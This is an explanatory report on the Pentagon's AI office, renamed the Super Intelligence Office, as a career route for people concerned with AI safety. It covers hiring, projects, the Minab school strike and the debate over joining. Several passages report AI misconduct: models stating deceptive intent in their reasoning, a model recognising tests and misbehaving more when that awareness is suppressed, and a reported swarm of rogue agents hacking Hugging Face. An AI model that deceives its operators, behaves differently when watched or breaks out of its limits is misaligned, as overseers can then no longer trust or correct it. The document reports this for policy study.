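# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as a career route for people concerned with AI safety

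## What the office does and how it hires

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings data tools and AI into military use within the US Department of Defense. It was formed in 2022 from four older bodies and was renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026. Its stated mission is to speed up adoption. It also holds department-wide responsibility for Responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful, and this is the main reason people concerned with AI safety consider working there. The executive branch has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, and recent job notices use that name, but the name in statute has not changed.

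### Merger, realignment and renaming

*Organization*, CDAO's official history, lists the office's four predecessors. The main one was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department set up in June 2018 to get AI into operational use and to coordinate AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. The Defense Digital Service was a software team close to the Secretary's office. The Chief Data Officer had a legal duty to make common data sets available across the department. Advana, short for "advancing analytics", was a data platform that the Pentagon comptroller's office started in 2019 to bring incompatible databases together for a financial audit.

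Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered the merger in December 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), JAIC had been under the department's Chief Information Officer, and Hicks put its successor directly under the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official. Hicks later said the aim was an "empowered" chief. The new office had to write strategy and policy for the whole department and remove barriers to adoption in organisations that did not answer to it, which is hard to do from a mid-level position. The merger remained formally incomplete because a 2019 statute kept the Chief Data Officer reporting through the Chief Information Officer.

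On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the office down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg's memo said the move would increase speed by putting AI research, engineering and deployment under one official. CDAO (2025) said it would accelerate the department's transformation. A defence official told the trade outlet MeriTalk that the change would add no layers of review and leave the office's statutory duties intact.

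Some analysts expected the move to make AI less of a priority. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed JAIC, said that moving an organisation out from under the Deputy Secretary sends the force the message "This isn't a priority", whatever the intent. But Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and that the office no longer had to maintain its own business office.

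Both camps judged the move by how fast AI would reach its users, and by that measure events so far favour the officials' view. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put the office in charge of seven priority projects. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, Hegseth also required any defence organisation that refuses the office data to justify the refusal within seven days. However, the justification goes to Michael, who can settle the matter or take it to the Deputy Secretary. The office has therefore gained work and attention but no longer reports directly to the department's top leadership. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, offers a precedent for concern. It once reported to the same Under Secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought the arrangement "impeded its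 influence". Congress later gave that unit a direct line to the Secretary by law, but it has not done the same for the AI office.

The renaming followed a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites and job titles. On 13 November, the department announced a new logo, a new website at SI.mil, and a promise that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The new name alters no existing AI regulation and marks no technical milestone (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

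The website redesign matters more to applicants than the name. Earlier in 2026, CDAO listed nine leaders on its site, including a deputy for policy and the directors of its two largest platforms. By late November, Vincent found, SI.mil named only Stanley and Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons declined to say who was running the Maven Smart System, the office's best-known programme, or to supply a current organisation chart. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty. Someone considering an offer this winter would have to ask at interview who their director was.

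### The work in 2026

Most of the office's effort goes into the seven "Pace-Setting Projects" of the January strategy. Three serve warfighting, two intelligence and two the department's internal business:

- Swarm Forge is a competition in which elite military units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with, and against, AI-enabled systems.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign through to carrying out strikes.
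- Ender's Foundry, which takes its name from a science-fiction novel about a boy trained on war games, builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about an adversary into weapons within hours, where the process has taken years.
- Project Grant is meant to make deterrence less static and more responsive. The official description goes little further than that.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's personnel access to commercial generative models.
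- Enterprise Agents is a playbook for building and deploying AI agents in office work.

Some of these have moved quickly. By the office's account, Swarm Forge, which it launched with US Special Operations Command, took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. Agent Network began with the Indo-Pacific Command, and the plan is to deploy the first targeting agents within a year. These two projects come closest to the use of force, and a safety-minded engineer might see them as the best reason to join the office or to stay away.

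GenAI.mil has the widest reach. The office launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified material, and has since added xAI's Grok. The January strategy calls for models at every classification level. About three million soldiers, civil servants and contractors could use it, and in 2026 the office counted one million unique users and nearly 40 million prompts, or roughly 40 per user.

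The Maven Smart System predates the seven projects and runs alongside them. The software company Palantir built it, and commanders use it to follow a battlefield, combine intelligence from many sources and direct forces. Its use has grown sharply in 2026. Vincent reports that this is largely because the department's leadership ordered the office to turn it into a "program of record", an established acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. Mapes described the Agent Network project as embedding AI agents in command systems such as Maven.

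Much of Advana, the department's audit tool, became the War Data Platform. So many officials had found uses for Advana that it strained under the load, and Hegseth split it into three parts: the core financial functions, general application services, and the War Data Platform, which holds the rest of the department's data. Mapes said that no AI capability the department deploys will succeed unless the department has its "data house in order", and much of the office's hiring follows from that view.

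### Kinds of job

Engineering posts mostly involve infrastructure. In one notice for the War Data Platform, CDAO sought a senior engineer to lead cloud, data and network specialists, supervise contractors and keep the platform's applications stable. The daily work in such posts is closer to running a large company's cloud systems than to research on model behaviour.

Programme managers decide what gets built and whether a contractor's work is acceptable. The most interesting example for readers concerned with AI safety is the Generative AI Program Manager post that CDAO (2026) advertised in May. The manager would work with leading AI companies and military users to prototype the newest models and evaluate them in structured experiments. On the same day, CDAO (2026) opened a post for a Generative AI Transformation Lead, a "senior evangelist" who would run training and outreach and get more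 of the department using the tools.

Testing appears in the 2026 notices mainly as part of other jobs. The programme manager's experiments measure operational effectiveness, and the duties include advising on assurance (showing that a system can be relied on). An IT project manager post that CDAO (2026) advertised in January covers risk assessments, incident response and support for the officials who authorise a system to run, but it focuses on cybersecurity. An earlier notice from CDAO's *Strategy and Policy Directorate* is closer to what a safety specialist would look for. It was for a technical expert to help write policy on standards for AI safety, security, assurance, and test and evaluation (measuring whether a system performs as required, and how it fails).

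CDAO still has policy jobs, though its recruiting pages give little sign of them. In its 2026 advertisement for a *Chief AI Architect*, the office told candidates, "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability." By July it was using its careers page, *Build with us*, to seek builders who care about shipped capability, "not policy decks". Between those dates, from 28 May to 25 June, CDAO (2026) was taking applications for a Strategy and Policy Analyst.

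The early 2024 version of that post was for an analyst who would formulate data and AI policy and advise senior leaders across the department on "complex and/or contentious" matters. The analyst in the 2026 notice would mainly do research for CDAO's own leadership, evaluating the office's programmes, recommending changes to its structure and methods, and writing up lessons learned. Some work on department-wide guidance remains. Two notices are thin evidence of a trend, but the later job looks more like management consulting than policymaking, and people who want to write rules for military AI may want to ask which of the two they would be doing.

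| Post advertised in 2026 | Open | Pay | Personnel system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT Project Manager | 23–27 January | $143,913–$187,093 | Cyber Excepted Service |
| Supervisory Computer Scientist | 8–12 May | $174,347–$197,200 | Cyber Excepted Service |
| Generative AI Transformation Lead | 20–27 May | $139,395–$191,900 | AcqDemo |
| Generative AI Program Manager | 20 May–3 June | $139,395–$191,900 | AcqDemo |
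| Strategy and Policy Analyst | 28 May–25 June | $104,349–$161,313 | AcqDemo |

The Cyber Excepted Service is a personnel system for the department's cyber and related civilian jobs, outside the competitive service in which most federal employees work. AI jobs became eligible in 2023, when the office added ten data and AI roles to the department's cyber workforce. Margie Palmieri, then the office's deputy chief, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to 'digitize' its workforce* that the system was attractive because it let the office hire directly and pay more than the general federal scale. AcqDemo, a separate system for acquisition staff, replaces the usual grades with a few broad pay bands. The 2024 policy analyst job was under the Cyber Excepted Service and the 2026 one was under AcqDemo, so an applicant cannot infer a job's terms from its title.

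### Getting in: one vacancy from start to finish

In May 2026, CDAO advertised for a *Supervisory Computer Scientist* in its War Data Platform directorate. The job was at Fort Hamilton in New York City, at grade 15, the top of the ordinary federal scale.

The first obstacle is the short application window. The notice opened on Friday 8 May. Its heading gave 13 May as the closing date, but the text set the deadline at 11:59:59 p.m. on Tuesday 12 May, which left three working days. January's IT project manager notice also ran from a Friday to a Tuesday. It is hard to prepare a federal application in that time without having most of it ready. For that reason alone, it is worth registering an interest on CDAO's application portal, which notifies people of suitable openings. Late applicants have little recourse. A successful application can also lead to other jobs, because the office may fill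 other vacancies from the same notice for 90 days.

Applicants must be US citizens, and men born after 1959 must have registered for Selective Service, the military draft list, or be exempt. This post also required a degree in computer science, or another bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science, at least 15 of them in mathematics and statistics, including calculus. A self-taught machine-learning engineer with a humanities degree would not qualify, however strong their record. The office encourages applicants to send project samples or a GitHub page, but these do not replace the coursework. Qualified military spouses and some disabled former reserve technicians get priority in placement, and veterans' preference applies.

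A selected candidate must then pass a suitability check and a drug test, and is subject to random drug testing during employment. The candidate must also hold a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the category that protects intelligence sources and methods. The 2024 and 2026 policy analyst posts required the same clearance, so applicants can't avoid it by choosing policy over engineering.

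New staff may have to serve a three-year trial period if they have not already completed one elsewhere in government. The War Data Platform engineering notice, which used a direct-hire authority, instead set a one-year probation, after which employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. Staff in Cyber Excepted Service jobs have no right to convert to the competitive service later.

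The computer scientist would earn between $174,347 and $197,200. The 2026 policy analyst's range starts $70,000 lower and ends $35,887 lower. Part of the gap reflects seniority, since the analyst post is two grades lower and has no supervisory duties.

### Temporary routes and outside posts

Much of the open recruitment in the second half of 2026 has been for fixed terms. The main channel is Tech Force, a government-wide programme run by the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). It has a target of about 1,000 fellows a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. In June, OPM and the department added a military branch to the programme. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes it as a campaign for hundreds of applicants, with engineers embedded "down to the unit level". The office's own careers page sent visitors to the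 listing for this branch.

MeriTalk reports that the fellowship pays $125,776 to $197,200 and, unlike a permanent post, lasts two years, with a possible extension to four. Under the USAJOBS notice, fellows have no right to further federal employment afterwards. They also need no degree, so self-taught engineers whom the May vacancy would have excluded can apply. Applicants complete a questionnaire, a general online assessment of up to about two hours and a 90-minute coding test before the résumé review and interview. Those who pass go onto a list from which agencies choose, unranked except that veterans come first. The clearance requirement is also looser. DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces 'War Force' effort* reports that candidates must be able to obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

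The notice offers fellows "unparalleled exposure to policymaking", a phrase that Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026) quotes. The listed duties are integrating software, modernising delivery pipelines, reviewing code and sitting on some working groups. An engineer on a two-year term may well meet policymakers, but nothing in the notice gives them a part in making policy. The notice also doesn't promise a place in the SIO, because several agencies hire from the same list. Anyone who wants to work there has to settle that with the hiring agency before accepting.

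The summer listing closed on 17 July. A successor, OPM's *Mission Engineer*, was accepting applications at the start of December 2026 for many vacancies in Washington. Like the summer listing, it covered both the department and other agencies. The jobs are not remote, and telework is allowed only in cases such as bad weather or office closures.

Contractors offer a way in without a civil service appointment. The defence contractor Core4ce has advertised for an *AI Ethics Policy Analyst* to write and review the department's Responsible AI policies, coordinate with its Responsible AI Council and draft reports for Congress. The job is closer to the interests of a safety-minded applicant than most jobs the office itself advertised in 2026, but the analyst works for Core4ce and advises the officials who make the decisions.

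## The arguments for and against working there

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to take jobs like these, but few have written about this office. Most of the arguments are about national security work in general, or AI companies that sell to the military, and they apply to the office with some adjustment. People hold roughly one of four views: they favor joining to make military AI safer, joining because defending a democracy is worth doing well, staying out, or taking some jobs and refusing others.

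### Joining to make military AI safer

The main career advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find work on the risks of advanced AI. Its November 2026 review, *AI safety in national security*, argues that some of the most dangerous uses of AI are in this field, from autonomous weapons to the intelligence analysis behind decisions to use force. It adds that relatively few people in the field know the full range of risks from advanced AI, so someone who does may be able to reduce some of the worst. 80,000 Hours also considers the US government one of the best places to work on stopping other actors from misusing AI, because it has the resources and the power to act.

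Defence money also shapes what AI companies build, so officials can press suppliers to add particular safety features. 80,000 Hours notes that insiders can also press against such features, and the department's own leadership has done so. In January 2026, according to Forecast International's *Anthropic and the U.S. DoD* (2026), Hegseth said that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars", reportedly referring to Anthropic. A programme manager who wants stricter terms may therefore have superiors who disagree.

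*Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives concrete examples of what a specialist in misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives other than the intended ones, could do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If government buyers mark a model down whenever this happens, developers have a reason to train away the evidence without fixing the problem. An official who knew the research would avoid setting such a test. *Off Target* also recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers and run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards catch it. The Generative AI Program Manager whom CDAO sought in May would have been well placed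 to propose both.

Mark Beall has made the appeal in stronger terms. Beall was JAIC's first director of AI strategy and policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall*. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a May 2025 talk, Beall told technologists that "your government needs you, not in advisory roles, but in positions of authority". Many people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability in every area, had kept away from Washington for fear of hastening it. As a result, Beall thinks, many officials do not know how soon it could arrive. Beall distinguishes a race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race towards superintelligence, which threatens everyone, and wants the US to win the first without causing disaster in the second. The office's seven Pace-Setting Projects all serve the race with China, so a recruit who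 cares mainly about superintelligence would have to bring that concern to the job.

Diane Staheli, who became CDAO's chief of Responsible AI in 2022, described the job in an interview, CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022). She came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, where her group had studied robustness, explainability and ethics, and she called the move "a natural evolution of my prior work". Her team was building tools for developers and programme managers, planning a curriculum for the whole department and starting an academic consortium. She also wanted to measure whether this work had any effect. CDAO's public affairs staff published the interview, so complaints would be unlikely, but it does show how much one specialist could start when the programme was new. The job did not prevent her from finding work elsewhere. The U.S.-China Economic and Security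 Review Commission's *Diane Staheli Bio* (2026) lists posts at the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and shows her back at Lincoln Laboratory by April 2026.

### Joining to defend a democracy

Other people need no safety rationale for working there. They believe that a democracy must be able to defend itself, that its forces will use AI to do so, and that this AI should work. The department's own view is similar. In *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, Mapes described a continuing focus on "getting the engineers as close as possible to the warfighter". In Defense Digital Service's *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31*, a leader of the service who moved to CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate wrote of delivering "responsible and secure AI capabilities for the warfighter". Here responsibility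 is a quality of good equipment, like security. People who think of it that way have little reason to expect it to conflict with speed.

80,000 Hours counts it as an advantage that the work can be fulfilling for people who also want to serve their country. That wish combines easily with worry about AI. Beall warned of losing control of superintelligence and, in the same talk, said the department should be "twice as lethal at half the cost".

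The war with Iran is the hardest case for this view. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air and missile campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported more than 170 deaths, most of them pupils. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System, which the office oversees, to identify priority targets in the campaign and help choose the weapons.

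Early accounts pointed to failures that better data systems might have prevented. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report about the investigation, says that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but somebody missed the analyst's note and the relevant systems did not exchange data. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. If these accounts are complete, connecting the department's databases is safety work, and an engineer on the War Data Platform may do more to protect civilians than an ethicist.

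Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role in the strike remained unresolved.

### Staying out

Opponents can make their case whether or not an AI system mistook the school at Minab for a target. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argues that this question is too narrow. Even where people supplied the faulty intelligence, AI can amplify the fault and make it routine, because it changes the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement. The obvious change is speed. Semafor reports that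 Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. At that rate, reviewers can easily miss a stale record about one building. Both sides can accept every published fact about Minab and still disagree about whether reviewers working at the old pace would have caught the mistake.

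On this view, an engineer who maintains the data systems contributes to killing, whatever their job title. That possibility is no longer remote, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, concluded from the Iran campaign that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting". Opponents also worry about contributing to surveillance, one of the issues in the department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

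The arms-race objection concerns a longer-term risk. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the US and China share an interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. It cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the nuclear race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than at any other time in its history. Anyone who helps the military adopt AI faster arguably adds to the pressure to race. Beall agrees that a race to superintelligence with China can only be "survived" and wants a treaty, but still concludes that technologists should join the government. Whether the danger of a race is a reason to stay out depends on whether a person inside would slow the dangerous part or speed it up.

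People in this field have refused such work before. The department launched Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with machine learning. *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* (Wildeford) recounts that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against their company's involvement, and that Google pulled out. The programme continued, and Drew Cukor, its original architect, now predicts a review after Minab of "where does the human belong in this process" (Albergotti 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*).

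80,000 Hours begins its list of drawbacks with the "real risk of doing harm", including by lending legitimacy to dangerous deployments. For someone who would join to improve safety, lending legitimacy is the most troubling drawback, because a respected safety specialist can lend more of it than an ordinary engineer.

### Whether safety language has lowered the standard

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, turn that worry into a full argument. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their reasoning runs as follows:

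1. To call a system safe, one needs a threshold: a level of risk above which somebody must act. For nuclear power Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.
2. In a democracy, technologists estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it society will accept. Starr regarded it as a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves.
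3. Nobody has set such thresholds for AI through a democratic process. AI companies and AI safety organisations have stepped in with their own, and justify them by a race with China and by "speculative" existential risks.
4. In the process they have changed what established terms mean. To an engineer, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. AI companies use the term for broad claims, for instance that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", and attach no number to them. Red-teaming in cybersecurity is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond. For AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, with no particular use in view.
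5. Military officials who answer for risk know the old meanings. When they meet the familiar words, they may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that the language of AI safety helps the military adopt AI faster and at a lower standard, and that this weakens the US because commercial models give attackers new openings. Their example is CDAO's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative models for defence. By their account, it tested general capabilities when it should have used established safety methods, and it ended with the creation of a cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

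Khlaaf and Myers West ask for tests of a specific use in a defined environment. CNAS's *Off Target* contains the best reply, although CNAS did not write it as one. Conventional testing works fairly well on conventional software because engineers can trace its rules. Neural networks learn from data, and nobody can tell from the code what they will do. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. That agent would have passed a test of the kind Khlaaf and Myers West want, as long as the test environment kept the coin on the right.

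Models can also detect when they are being tested. In some misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. An assessor trained only in the older methods would not know to check for this awareness.

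Safety specialists' worry about loss of control is also no longer "speculative". By the autumn of 2026, 80,000 Hours was discussing a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of this answers the point about thresholds. CNAS proposes better ways to find misalignment but doesn't say how much misalignment should lead a commander to refuse a system. Its paper was also supported by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, a kind of connection that Khlaaf and Myers West distrust. Their account of motive looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2025, because the department no longer needs borrowed safety terms to justify haste. It said in its January 2026 strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The two papers use different vocabularies, but both call for tests that resemble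 real use and oppose relying on developers to vouch for their own models. Someone who takes a testing job can address the concerns in both by asking what a system is for, how often it is allowed to fail and who set that limit.

### Taking some jobs and refusing others

A dispute about OpenAI best illustrates the case for choosing among jobs. In late February 2026, the company agreed to deploy its models on the department's classified network, hours after the department blacklisted Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that Altman stood by the agreement but admitted the "optics don't look good".

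The next day the argument reached the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them work on AI safety. Nick (2026), in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, called on 80,000 Hours to take every OpenAI job off its job board and amend any articles that recommended working there. Raemon (2024) had made the same demand in July 2024, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, on the grounds that the company was manipulative, reckless and neglectful of safety. The Pentagon deal added war to the objections. A commenter called Kestrel quoted 80,000 Hours' 2015 list of harmful jobs, which ranked weapons research sixth. The reasoning was that new weapons spread until both sides have them, and the remaining wars become more destructive.

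Another commenter, Dicentra, defended working at OpenAI. Dicentra wrote that the case had long not rested on trusting the company. OpenAI may well build a superintelligence, so it matters that it has a good safety team. NickLaing replied that 80,000 Hours should then say this openly and warn recruits that they would need to strongly resist what they heard inside or they would forget why they had joined, and that hiding their intentions from colleagues would wear them down. Alex Parry added that most machine-learning engineers lack the temperament and political skill for this. Readers gave Dicentra's comment a score of 4, NickLaing's reply 24 and Kestrel's quotation 51. These scores are weak evidence of opinion beyond the thread, but readers there clearly favoured the sceptics.

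Dicentra's argument applies only partly to the office, which buys frontier models and does not train them. A specialist there can influence how the military uses a model more directly than how it is developed. NickLaing's warnings apply in full. 80,000 Hours cautions that people in national security may have no colleagues whose main motive is AI safety, and that many roles limit how they live and express themselves. But many of these roles are less technical than applicants might expect, and getting on with people, writing clearly and briefing busy officials often matter more than technical skill. Recruits must also be comfortable working alongside the military and serving US interests specifically, which may be hard for someone concerned with humanity as a whole.

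Someone who takes the conditional view might accept work in testing, security or policy and refuse anything on Swarm Forge or the targeting side of Agent Network. Security is the easiest of these to defend. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* recommends it as a career in its own right, and describes work that still resembles conventional information security but needs new techniques. But a job title is a poor guide to which roles are acceptable. Securing a targeting system also improves it, and the co-option argument applies most strongly to testing, the work that a cautious applicant would choose first. An applicant could learn more by asking in an interview what happens when a test goes badly, and whether the tester can delay a release or only record the findings.

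This view also involves deciding in advance what would make you leave. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal*, she objected that OpenAI had not defined its guardrails before the announcement. OpenAI said it had red lines against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Platformer's *What is OpenAI going to do when the truth comes out?* relayed reports that the deal contained fewer restrictions than Anthropic's had. A condition about process, like Kalinowski's, is easier to check from the inside than a general resolve to leave if things get bad. Someone at the office might decide to leave if ordered to approve a system without seeing its test results, or if transferred from office software to targeting. Writing such conditions down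 and giving them to a friend helps with the problem of forgetting that NickLaing raised. Much of the work is secret, so a person who resigns may be unable to explain why in public, and the resignation would then put less pressure on the employer than Kalinowski's did.

### Where the positions part

These views differ on two questions of fact. The first is whether testing and Responsible AI work inside the office changes what the military fields. The second is whether staff have enough influence to bring about such changes, and enough job security to keep pressing when their advice is unwelcome. Joining for the sake of safety makes sense only if the answer to both is yes. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the testing will mostly legitimise systems the department would field anyway. A record of systems that the department delayed, altered or cancelled after bad results would be evidence against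 their view. People who would take only some jobs in the office can use the answers to decide which ones.

The moral disagreement is over whether it is right to help the US military use force more effectively, and evidence about the office would not settle it. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part in killing would refuse a testing job even if every test were rigorous and commanders always acted on the results. People who believe they have a duty to help defend a democracy would take a data engineering job there even if the office's safety staff had no influence.

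## Whether its testing and Responsible AI work constrains what is fielded

The office writes the department's guidance on Responsible AI, but the department's components (the military services, combatant commands and defence agencies) carry out most of it. The components also run most of the AI projects and decide what goes into use, so the office constrains them only as far as its guidance is binding or they find it useful.

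### Principles, tenets and the Pathway

The programme rests on five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: people exercise judgement and care, and remain answerable for what an AI system does.
- Equitable: the department takes steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the staff involved understand the technology, and others can audit its data, design and documentation.
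- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) lists them as governance, warfighter trust, product and acquisition, requirements validation, the Responsible AI ecosystem, and workforce. Requirements validation means building the principles into a system's written requirements. It bears most directly on what the military fields, because programmes test systems against those requirements.

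The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the tenets into 64 pieces of work and assigned each to a named part of the department. Components had to appoint Responsible AI leads, who would report to CDAO within a year on best practices, failure modes and ways of reducing risk. FedScoop noted that officials also had to give users and developers a way to report concerns. Components had to find the staff and resources themselves.

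The fullest outside account of the programme is *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. It shows that the department never meant Responsible AI mainly to restrict the use of AI. The Pathway's rationale was that trustworthy systems would overcome users' hesitation and so speed up adoption.

Officials told GAO that three groups within the office share the work. The Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for removing policy barriers. The Policy Branch plans new AI policy and changes to existing policy. It uses "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare a particular use of AI with current policy and look for gaps and safety problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools across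 the department and share them.

Little of this guidance is binding. The Department of Defense Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of CDAO's governance work found that a directive setting out the office's role, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later, as was the accompanying instruction. Officials at CDAO and in the Chief Information Officer's organisation said the missing policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. The department has since issued the directive, but the tenets still have only the force of a memo, as Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, noted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). CDAO described its Responsible AI Toolkit, the main aid to applying the principles, as "a voluntary process".

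### What testers do

CDAO's testers spend much of their effort helping testers elsewhere in the department. According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), the office's assurance team writes up good practice, builds tools and assesses programmes. One aim is to help testers with no machine-learning background reach an "80-90% solution".

In May 2024, CDAO published four frameworks for testing AI (CDAO 2024). Model testing covers the model and its data, including bias and drift (loss of accuracy as conditions change). Human systems integration testing covers how far users trust the system and how much attention it demands. Systems integration testing checks that the AI works reliably and securely with the equipment around it, and operational testing checks its performance on realistic missions. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page also points testers to the Joint AI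 Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of software tools for testing models and making the results reproducible.

A principle can be turned into a measurable requirement. Suppose the Army wants software that picks out military trucks in drone footage. The reliability principle calls for a defined use, so the requirement specifies daylight footage of open country. With invented numbers, it might also say that the software must find at least 90 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flag at most 2 per cent of civilian vehicles.

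Testers run the software on new footage containing 1,000 military trucks and 5,000 civilian vehicles. It finds 930 of the trucks (93 per cent) and wrongly flags 75 civilian vehicles (1.5 per cent), so it passes. But 40 of the 75 errors come from the 500 civilian vehicles filmed in the hour before sunset, an error rate of 8 per cent. Somebody has to decide whether to retrain the software or restrict the hours when it is used.

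Real conditions may be harder still. If only one vehicle in 100 is military, then 10,000 vehicles include 100 military trucks and 9,900 civilian vehicles. The software would flag about 93 of the trucks and 149 of the civilian vehicles, so roughly six in ten alerts would be wrong even though the system met its requirement.

Much then depends on the people who review the alerts. Suppose analysts with plenty of time reject 95 per cent of the false alerts, and analysts with ten seconds for each reject 70 per cent. The first group would fail to reject false alerts on about seven civilian vehicles, and the second group on 45. So before a system goes into use, testers can measure how time pressure affects reviewers, a central issue in the argument over Minab.

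Once the software is in use, staff check a random sample of 500 civilian vehicles by hand every week. At the tested error rate, they expect seven or eight false flags. Fifteen or more would occur by chance in about one week in 100, so at 15 a named officer suspends the software until engineers find the cause. The governable principle requires that someone be able to suspend it. Testing has to continue after fielding because, as the Department of Defense explains on its engineering website, machine learning has no theory that would let testers extrapolate safely beyond the cases they tried.

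In this example, the constraints on fielding are the limit of 2 per cent and the trigger of 15. The Army would set both, though CDAO could advise on them.

CDAO's advice does reach people elsewhere in the Department of Defense. The department's separate office for developmental testing gave CDAO's frameworks their own section in its guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Developmental testing helps engineers design a system and verifies that it meets its technical specifications, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

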